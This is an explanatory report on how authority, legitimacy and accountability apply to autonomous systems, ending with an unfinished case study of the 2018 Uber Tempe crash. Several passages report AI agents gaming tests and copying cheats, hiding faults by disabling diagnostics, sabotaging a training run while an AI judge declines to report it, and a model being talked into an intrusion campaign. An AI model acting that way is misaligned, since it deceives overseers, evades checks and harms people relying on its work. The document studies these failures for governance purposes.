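# Authority Outside the Machine: Why Accountability After Harm Often Fails to Prevent It in Autonomous Systems

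## What authority, legitimacy and accountability mean for a machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, automatic trading programs and AI agents (trained models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Each acts on the authority of a company, public body or private person that has the right to do something and has passed part of that right to the machine. People can keep the machine within the limits of that right in two quite different ways, illustrated by a cash machine and an office rulebook.

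*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Erik P's 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), describes a Citibank customer who asks a Bank of America cash machine for $200 on a Saturday. The machine pays out only after separate institutions confirm the customer's identity, the standing of the account, the relationship between the two banks and compliance with regulation. The banks settle on Monday, using the record the withdrawal created. By contrast, a company's spending policy might say "do not overspend". An employee who overspends breaks the policy and may lose their job, but the payment still goes through because the payment software does not check the policy.

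The spending policy is an example of external authority, which exists only in laws, policies, ethics codes or contracts that the system does not check when it acts. The cash machine has built-in authorisation, a check inside the system that must succeed before an action can take effect. The component that makes this check and allows, refuses or suspends the action is an authorisation gate. A deployer (the organisation that puts a system into use and decides what it may access) can have both external authority and built-in authorisation. The cash machine's record also lets the banks work out afterwards who bears a loss, and a policy that no gate enforces may still restrain an employee who expects an audit.

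### Ability, permission and authority

Suppose a purchasing clerk's contract limits payments to £5,000, but the clerk's login allows payments of any size. The clerk is able to pay out £50,000. The clerk also has permission in the computer engineer's sense, which is a setting that lets a user take a certain kind of action. But the clerk lacks the authority to make that payment, because authority is the right to decide or act in a given matter, and the contract doesn't give the clerk that right above £5,000.

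The contract is often enough to keep a human clerk within its limits without technical controls, since the clerk knows about it and can ask when in doubt. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (a digital identity industry group), Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems lack this kind of judgement, so without explicit controls they act up to the limit of what they can do. That describes a trading program better than a recent AI agent, which can read a contract and ask about it but can still break it.

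In Bucci and Lu's account, a machine has no authority of its own and exercises only what a person or organisation has delegated to it. The delegated authority is normally narrower than the original, and the giver can withdraw it. Having authority is also separate from doing the job well. A system may perform a task accurately without having the authority to do it, or cause a bad outcome while acting within limits that someone set badly.

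Software at any gate checks a credential that stands for a right, because it cannot inspect the right itself. Bucci and Lu note that credentials leave out many of the conditions and purposes of the original grant. A cash machine, for example, gives money to a thief who has the card and the PIN, because every check succeeds even though nobody entitled to authorise the withdrawal wanted it.

Legitimacy is what makes a claim to authority justified, for instance lawful process, consent or a democratic mandate. Philosophers developed the idea for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* distinguishes de facto authority from legitimate authority, and both from power. On the usual account, a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them, or at least the officials, believe it has a right to rule. Its authority is legitimate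 only if it is also morally justified. Power is the ability to make people comply through threats and offers, with or without such belief or justification. Thomas Hobbes saw no point in separating accepted from justified authority, since he thought anyone able to keep order deserved obedience. Most later writers disagree with him, but they also disagree about whether consent, good results or democratic equality justifies authority, and that dispute has since spread to automated power.

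Part of this applies fairly directly to machines. Staff may come to treat the decisions of a refund-approval program as final, even though nobody with power over refunds delegated any of it to the program. Their acceptance gives the program only something like de facto authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists also hold that a legitimate command binds because of its source, not its content. Similarly, whether a machine was entitled to act depends on where its authorisation came from, and one can answer that without deciding whether the action was wise.

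### Answering for an act, before and after

The most widely used definition of accountability in this field comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to a ruined reputation. These consequences must be possible but need not occur. A company that posts its machine's logs online becomes more transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable under this definition, because no particular body is yet questioning it.

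Lechterman (2021) reports in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that some philosophers would treat the AI system itself as the accountable actor when it does harm, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. That looks more like repair than like calling someone to account. It seems better to look for the actor among the machine's manufacturers, deployers and operators, and then to ask which forum each of them faces. Lechterman uses an example from the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in which the World Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A deployer can similarly give detailed reports to its board but none to a pedestrian harmed by its machine.

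Bovens calls accountability "in nature retrospective", since actors explain themselves after the fact. Retrospective accountability works through investigation, blame, compensation or punishment, and one of its main instruments is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm. But Bovens also notes that people adjust their conduct when they expect to answer for it later. He distinguishes accountability from control, which is broader and includes orders, incentives and other ways of directing conduct in advance. The cash machine's check is a form of control, while a tribunal that hears a customer's complaint about a withdrawal is a forum for accountability.

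Responsibility, too, can be prospective, meaning a duty someone has before an act, or retrospective, meaning answering for the act once it is done. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, breaking the tube and killing her colleagues, few people would condemn her, even though she caused the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is to blame. She also has a duty to make sure that her tubes have no cracks, and she is open to blame if she neglects it. Retrospective judgements are therefore often based on a duty the person already had.

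### The responsibility gap and its critics

In an influential paper, *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines break the usual way of deciding who is responsible for an outcome. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for outcomes they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies how it will behave. An operator who uses it as specified takes on responsibility for the result, as when a candle in normal use burns the house down, while the manufacturer is responsible if the product departs from its specification, as when the candle explodes. Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross, steers by those memories and drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer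 wrote a suitable algorithm correctly, and the rover acquired the facts behind its decision only on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. Society can either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. He does not expect a human supervisor to close the gap where the machine has better information or works too fast, as with a system controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, or where people use the machine because no expert is available, as with a cancer-diagnosis program in a remote area.

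Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. In the culpability gap he described, AI makes prediction and control so difficult that people who acted wrongly have a legitimate excuse, as after an avoidable road crash that no individual could have foreseen. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient what lies behind a computer-aided diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain themselves to a public forum, and it grows as discretion moves from case officers to programmers and private contractors whose work few outsiders examine. The active responsibility gap, the only one that concerns duties before the act, exists where designers, managers or users do not recognise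 their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, soldiers who know the law of war may still break it with a new weapon because their training was too short. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, through the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. They also worry that people who can count on a valid excuse have less reason to take care.

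Other philosophers deny that there is any such gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that can cope with new technology. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If one can trace responsibility for what the machine did to some human, that human can answer for it, and there is no gap. If one cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then the demand that somebody be responsible was mistaken from the start, and again nothing is missing. (Danaher himself accepts that gaps exist and thinks some of them welcome.)

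*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also denies the responsibility gap, and warns against confusing it with ignorance about who is to blame. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Many people were responsible, though it was hard to divide the responsibility among them. Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI also produces an abundance of responsibility. He holds that people must answer morally for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck owes the parents an explanation, though he may deserve no punishment. If an AI system were driving instead, the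 engineers, testers, compliance officers and users behind it would be candidates for the same duty. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion. He grants that developers may not be blameworthy but holds that they must take responsibility anyway, because the system is so closely bound up with their own agency.

Tigard's dilemma works well as an argument about who deserves blame, but it addresses the purposes of blame less well. If there was no fitting target, nobody escaped blame they deserved, but the incentive to take care is still missing and the victim may go without compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related objection to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers know roughly what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but people dispute what precautions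 are reasonable for AI systems.

An accountability gap, as this report uses the term, is a harm for which no one can make the people who could have prevented it answer, or for which they answer too late to prevent it. (Lechterman uses the phrase differently, for a systematic failure to agree on who owes an account to whom, or to deliver the account.) Such a gap can exist even when the culprit is known. Suppose that investigators trace a death to one careless engineer within a week, a court convicts her and an insurer pays the family. There is no gap in Matthias's sense and nothing for Tigard to object to, but the question of why nothing stopped the machine remains. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* similarly distinguishes the difficulty of identifying whom to blame, which a successful prosecution resolves, from a "control misalignment", where control over the machine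 is badly distributed, which a prosecution does not fix.

Taken literally, the timing part of the definition covers every harm, because answering for a harm always comes after it. It is a criticism only if someone could have put an effective check in place earlier without too great a burden, or if answering for one harm does nothing to prevent the next. Whether keeping authority outside the machine fails to prevent harm in this stricter sense depends on the particular case.

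### The model and the deployed system

What authority means also depends on whether one is discussing the model or the deployed system. The model is the trained component that selects actions. The deployed system includes the model, its tools and permissions, any checks on what it does, and its operators. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, distinguishes three questions: whether the model responds safely in tests, whether the whole robot performs to the required standard, and whether this robot may do this kind of task at this site. A robot that works unsupervised in a warehouse may need supervision in a care home, even though the robot is the same. *ARC* treats ability as a property of the system, but says that permission, its term for something close to authority, depends on the setting.

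One of Eide and Holt's examples is a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot may be able to fetch it, but they think it should refuse politely, alert the nurses and record the exchange. A designer could try to get this response by training the model to treat medication as outside its role. The designer could also fit the medicine cabinet with a lock that opens only with a nurse's credential, so that keeping the insulin from the robot does not depend on the model's judgement.

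Training of this sort makes a refusal more likely, but in Erik P's terms it shapes dispositions and does not enforce limits while the system is running. Eide and Holt report that when Google DeepMind tested leading models of 2025, since superseded, on instructions about the physical limits of a particular robot body, every model broke the constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. Later models may do much better, but training still leaves some rate of failure. The lock, by contrast, stays shut even in an emergency when any sensible carer would want it open, and it does not prevent the many things a robot can do wrong away from the cabinet.

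Written instructions to a model fall between a policy document and a check that can stop an action. If the deployer types "never handle medication" into the text the model receives before each task, the rule is inside the deployed system and will probably influence what the model does, but it cannot block an action. According to Bucci and Lu, a common source of governance failure is the assumption that a system configured with rules will automatically enforce them. When a company reports after an accident that its AI "was not allowed" to do what it did, one still has to ask whether the prohibition was in a policy document, in the model's instructions or in a check that could have stopped the action.

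## The argument that authority kept outside the machine leaves harm unprevented

In 2026 several writers on scientific computing, military policy and software engineering argued that a written limit does little to hold back an autonomous system, and that the bodies which judge its conduct afterwards come too late. None of them states the whole argument, but their claims fit together into six steps:

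1. People record a machine's authority in laws, policies, ethics codes and contracts that the machine does not check when it acts.
2. A lack of authority therefore does not stop it from acting.
3. It acts faster, or more often, than people can review.
4. So people first ask whether it was entitled to act after harm has occurred, when the question reaches governance and ethics bodies.
5. The consequences then fall on people and firms, and not on the component that chose the action.
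6. So holding someone to account does not prevent the harm.

The argument's premises describe how organisations run such systems, and evidence can count for or against them. The conclusion is inferred from these premises, but they don't give it enough support.

### Rules that the machine does not check

Burak Oktenli applies the first steps of this argument to weapons in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. A Department of Defense directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Oktenli objects that the directive sets this requirement without supplying a mechanism for meeting it. Once a unit has fielded a system with a tool that lets it act, nothing in the system's design guarantees that anyone exercises that judgment before the action is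 complete.

Ricardo Rubio Albacete and David Forbes make the complaint more generally in self-published work. Rubio Albacete, who proposes a software design called the Authority Management Overlay, argues that governance usually sits outside the execution path, the chain of operations through which software carries out an action. Systems therefore act before anyone has verified their legitimacy, and are "monitored rather than governed". Forbes is more concerned with authority that lapses. In a short essay that accompanies his dissertation, *Authority, Refusal, and Resilience in Autonomous Systems*, he argues that because engineers have become good at keeping systems running through faults, a system can still work normally by every technical measure after the authority behind it has gone. He says systems that cannot refuse, wait or give up authority "fail by continuing" rather than failing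 safely.

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The episode partly fits the argument, since the software had no way to apply the rule. But institutions sometimes address who is entitled to use a system before harm occurs, even when the software cannot. Anthropic did so here, presumably because it expected to answer for a breach.

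A lack of authority does sometimes stop a machine. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems on which they could get full marks only by breaking a written rule, and 93% of the agents working alone obeyed it. The other 7% broke it, though, and the rule was in the agents' instructions, whereas a company's spending policy may be in a document that no agent reads.

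### Review at machine speed

A person could still catch the exceptions if there were time to look. The AI company Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, fake solutions then spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. A supervisor who was away for that time would have missed the spread. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting, but, as Vaid notes, they lacked the tools to stop it.

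Oktenli draws the stronger conclusion that if a weapon acts by default while a human only watches, any action it finishes before the human can intervene was in practice taken without authority. That seems wrong as a general rule. An automatic sprinkler has the building owner's authority to soak an office during a fire, even though nobody approves it at the time. People can authorise a kind of action in advance, but speed takes away the chance to notice that a particular action falls outside what they meant. Oktenli is more convincing about sequences of actions. An agent may make hundreds of small decisions a minute about where to move, what to scan and what to open. Each may be permissible while the combination causes harm, and someone who judges the actions one at a time will not see that harm.

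Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider software teams in which AI agents write changes to a program, automatic tests check them, and a person must approve each one before it goes live. They reduce the mismatch to two rates. *G* is the rate at which the agents produce decisions that need approval, and *H* is the rate at which a reviewer can understand those decisions well enough to take responsibility for them.

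Suppose it takes 20 minutes to understand a change and a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, so *H* is 18 a day. The reviewer can study every change if the agents submit 15 a day, but if they submit 300, *G* is nearly 17 times *H*, and the reviewer has only 72 seconds per change to clear the queue. That is too little time to work out what a change does and how it might fail. The reviewer will probably check whether the tests passed and click "approve", and the log will record the same approval as it would after 20 minutes of study.

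Romanchuk and Bondar say that a responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, but those may rest on the agent's own report that it finished the job. The model has a threshold, *τ*, and review no longer affects the decision once *G* exceeds *τ* × *H*. Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure *τ*, and say their argument requires only that it exists.

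The argument also depends on five conditions: agents can outproduce any fixed reviewing capacity, every decision requires a recorded human approval, nobody owns decisions in batches, the organisation values throughput over careful review, and authority attaches to single decisions. Many software teams probably meet most of these, but a firm can change several of them. It could hire 17 reviewers for the 300 changes, though it would need 34 if the agents doubled their output. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest slowing the agents down, making somebody responsible for a whole batch or system, or letting the system deploy its own changes while the organisation accepts liability. Each option has drawbacks, and they think firms drift into the vacuum because doing so lets them avoid choosing.

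Their claim that extra automatic tests make things worse, by drawing reviewers' attention from the code to the list of passed tests, is more doubtful. A test that catches a fault prevents the damage even if nobody understood the code. The vacuum is a shortage of people who can answer for decisions, but a decision that nobody understood may still be safe.

Asking about authority earlier does not by itself solve the problem. In this model, a person with authority must approve every change before it takes effect. The question therefore comes before the act, as critics of external authority want, but it still gets no serious answer.

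### Consequences that land on someone else

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, is the main source for the claim that consequences do not reach the component that acted. He argues that people trust human operators with powerful equipment partly because institutions can damage an operator's future for misusing it. This pressure is often weak or unfair, but it exists before the operator makes any decision. An AI system has no career to lose and no fear of prison. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down the system, but these are repairs, and the prospect of them gives it no personal stake when it chooses an action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

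His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed series of physics simulations on a supercomputer. The agent can read the error logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. Suppose the runs are failing because of a real physical instability, or because a quantity that should stay constant is drifting. The agent could get the job to finish by adding artificial damping, accepting less precise answers or switching off the diagnostic that reports the drift. Each fix completes the task but hides evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist who did this knowingly would risk their standing if colleagues found out. When an agent does it, people investigate and change the deployment afterward, but no comparable risk influenced the agent's choice.

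Better foresight would not give an agent a reason to avoid harm. An agent might predict that a looser tolerance will conceal the fault and choose it anyway because the deployment rewards finished jobs. DeBardeleben also considers building AI systems that care about their own survival or reputation, so that penalties could deter them. He thinks this might well backfire, since such a system would have reasons to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

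He separates four mechanisms that people tend to treat as solutions to one problem:

| Mechanism | What it acts on | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) | The model's behaviour | Steer its outputs and use of tools | Give the model a stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | A human actor | Make the actor's future depend on present choices | Carry over to a machine without such stakes |
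| Liability | The deployer or vendor | Give organisations reason to prevent and repair harm | Reach the model except through deployment choices |
| Structural trust (limits and review around the system) | The operating set-up | Restrict authority and keep actions reviewable and reversible | Turn the model into a responsible actor |

One can accept this table without seeing a defect in it. Bryson's *Limits of Autonomy* (2026) defines responsibility as something a society's moral agents assign to each other, and accountability as the society's capacity to trace it. If that is right, people and firms should bear the consequences, and a sanction on the software would fall on the wrong party. DeBardeleben largely agrees. He does not want to make the model a legal person or take blame off the deployer. He also objects to describing the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face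 in July 2026 as a model that "went rogue", because human choices had defined the episode. He complains instead that something is missing at the moment of action.

### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tracing responsibility to people may be harder when several people and AI agents influence one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that beyond a certain degree of machine autonomy it becomes impossible. They ask for an allocation of responsibility that meets four requirements:

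- Nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they did not help to cause.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops with at least one human and one AI agent. In a hospital, for instance, a diagnostic program may feed a treatment program, whose advice goes to a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic program. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, and multiply them. *Λ* is the lowest product in the loop. They assume that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that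 causal influence and foresight go together. From these assumptions they derive that no member of the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*.

If the loop has *C* members and outsiders have no causal influence on the outcome, the members' shares of responsibility can total at most *C* × (1 − *Λ*). The shares must total 1, so no acceptable allocation exists when *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*C*. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. If *Λ* is 0.70, each member can bear at most 0.30, so the total is at most 0.90 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is unassigned. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and explanations cannot remove this shortfall unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy.

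It is unclear how well the theorem fits real deployments. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented cases, and the theorem applies to none of them as first specified. The hospital scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667. A trading firm with eight AI agents scores 0.621 and crosses the threshold only after they raise its autonomy figures. The third case, an elected government whose officials review everything its AI systems produce, has no feedback loop, so the theorem does not apply however autonomous the systems are. Simulations of 3,000 random collectives matched the predictions, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that these test whether the model is consistent. Nobody has yet estimated the autonomy scores of a working system.

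The cap on responsibility is a bigger problem. Suppose a poisoner gives a victim a dose with a 30 per cent chance of killing, and the victim dies. Under the four requirements, the poisoner can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility and the other 70 per cent belongs to nobody, although no machine was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the foresight of everyone who contributed always adds up to at least 1. Courts, by contrast, often hold people fully liable for harms that were unlikely but foreseeable.

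The model also leaves out the most obvious candidate for blame, the company that set up the loop and could have switched it off. That company has surely helped to cause what the loop does, but the proof assumes that only the loop's members causally influence the critical outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Companies can already owe damages under the law, so the theorem is at most a warning about dividing blame among individuals and gives little reason to think that no one can be made to pay.

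### When agents see a cheat rejected

If sanctions on a firm seem too indirect, one could try sanctioning the agents in a similar way. Vaid's 17 experiments come close to testing this. They used 20,111 agents in total, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model. One test in each programming problem required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team versions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

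Agents cheated in 94% of cases when the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. Vaid then added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate "was penalized". Copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 still cheated.

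Reading about a penalty changed what some agents did, even though none had a career to protect, but most still copied the cheat. Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents may take acceptance as permission. When Vaid merely told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told this. The other is that the record supplies a method. A rejected cheat is still working code that other agents can see, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing it would stop the spread. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection as long as nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

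These results come from one kind of task, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results also vary widely. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In simulated networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

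Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat gives only partial protection, which is right if the aim is to discourage other agents from trying. But the reviewer worked almost perfectly as an authorisation gate, since it would have kept 171 of 172 cheats out of any program that used only approved code. The automatic tests were also a gate, but they checked the wrong thing, and the agents treated whatever passed as allowed.

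### From consequences to prevention

The final step of the argument moves from "the consequences fall on people and firms" to "accountability does not prevent the harm". This follows only if consequences for a firm do not affect what its machines can do, and DeBardeleben concedes that they do. Organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and what evidence to keep, and he accepts that liability can make them more careful in these choices. He says that his own argument depends on this.

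A penalty cannot undo an accident, but the threat of one can help prevent it because the threat exists beforehand. In the simulation agent example, suppose the laboratory expects to lose its funding if it publishes results from runs with a disabled diagnostic. It then has a strong reason to take away the agent's power to disable diagnostics, or to require a second approval for the change. Either measure stops the agent from disabling diagnostics on its own, even though it has no fear of penalties and doesn't know about the funding. Economists who study liability rely on this kind of anticipation.

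DeBardeleben's considered position is narrower than the six-step argument. He writes that organisational accountability has to become part of the deployment before the action occurs, or else "it arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". That seems correct, and it makes the dispute a practical one about how often firms build accountability in beforehand. They are less likely to do so if they expect nobody to trace the harm to them, which is a real possibility when an agent has quietly weakened a diagnostic over many runs. They may also judge that the penalty is smaller than the gain from moving fast, or fail to imagine the harm before it happens. A lesson that takes a firm six months to absorb does not help much against a fault that spreads in 27 minutes, though it may help against the next one.

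We can reasonably conclude that the prospect of answering for harm prevents it only when it leads somebody to limit the system beforehand. An authorisation gate is one such limit, but a firm could also train the model differently, give it fewer tools or decide not to deploy it. If the firm added the gate because it feared a lawsuit, accountability after harm contributed to the prevention.

### What "inside" can mean

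Writers who want to move authority inside the machine may mean the model's trained dispositions, a check elsewhere in the deployed system, or legitimacy itself. The argument supports some of these much more strongly than others.

Training can make a model more inclined to respect limits, as the record of Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments suggests. Training answers the complaint that the machine never considers its authority, but not the complaint that nothing stops it when it misjudges that authority. Oktenli adds that an adversary can persuade a model to abandon its restraint. He cites an attack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. The model may have been disposed to act only with authority, but it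 wrongly believed it had that authority.

Oktenli and DeBardeleben mainly want a check elsewhere in the deployed system, and the argument supports this version best. Oktenli would put the check outside the model but inside the fielded weapon, at the point of action, where an attacker cannot influence it by argument. If authorisation for a high-stakes action does not arrive in time, the weapon aborts. Forbes similarly holds that authority should shrink as uncertainty grows, and that refusing to act without enough authority is correct behaviour. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, addresses decisions whose authority no longer holds when an agent executes them, as when a manager approves a payment in the morning and withdraws the approval at noon. A check at the moment of payment would catch the withdrawal, which a morning check would miss.

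Rubio Albacete takes this version too far by claiming that once execution has begun, governance can only observe or audit. A driver can brake halfway through a bad manoeuvre, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer. DeBardeleben accordingly asks for a way to stop or undo actions as well as a check before they begin. He also wants the process that proposes an action to be separate from the one that approves it, which is difficult. In Anthropic's simulations, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A second model with the same inclinations as the first is not an independent check. Even with good separation, DeBardeleben claims only that his proposals would reduce risk.

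Rubio Albacete describes software that verifies legitimacy before every action, and elsewhere separates how an organisation establishes authority from how it delegates a mandate and constrains operations. The software can check the mandate and the operation, but it can hardly check whether the people at the top were entitled to issue the mandate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, treats legitimacy as the question of why those who control such a system are entitled to make its decisions, which comes before the question of whether the decisions are fair. It also argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy or efficiency. A program that stops benefit payments might be accurate and popular, and might check every action flawlessly, even though the agency running it had no right to hand those decisions to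 a program.

GARP's *Who May Command*, a 2026 essay on authority over AI, adds the condition that the human authority must have a mandate from the people it governs, exercise it openly, and be subject to appeal and removal. A few parts of this condition can be built into a machine. For example, a gate can store an emergency decree's expiry date and refuse to act on the decree the next day. But courts, parliaments and voters have to decide whether the decree was justified, and they may well do so after the machine has acted.

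## The Uber test car in Tempe and the safety driver who was blamed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, an employee at the wheel whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is detailed enough to show which limits on the car were stated but not enforced, and which people could have prevented the death.

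### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was doing about 44 mph, just under the limit of 45.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg, and where it expected her to go | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle; no path predicted | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object; staying still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; staying still | |
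| 3.9 | Vehicle; moving along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; staying still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; moving along the lane to the car's left | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object; still, and partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
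| 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | Alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never recognised that she was walking across the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also assumed that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

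Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over, although it did not alert her. Uber added the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software braked hard only if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

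These limits made it almost impossible for the car to avoid a collision it detected late. Its braking could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum these limits allowed, and it had 1.2 seconds left. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts Herzberg about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency, so the car needed to brake at a little over 8 m/s² to stop before reaching her. Immediate full braking would probably have cut the impact speed sharply, even if the car had still hit her.

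The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, the factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

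Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route, but its records show no interaction at that point. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played, according to Fox News. In either version, she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

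### What authorised the car to be there

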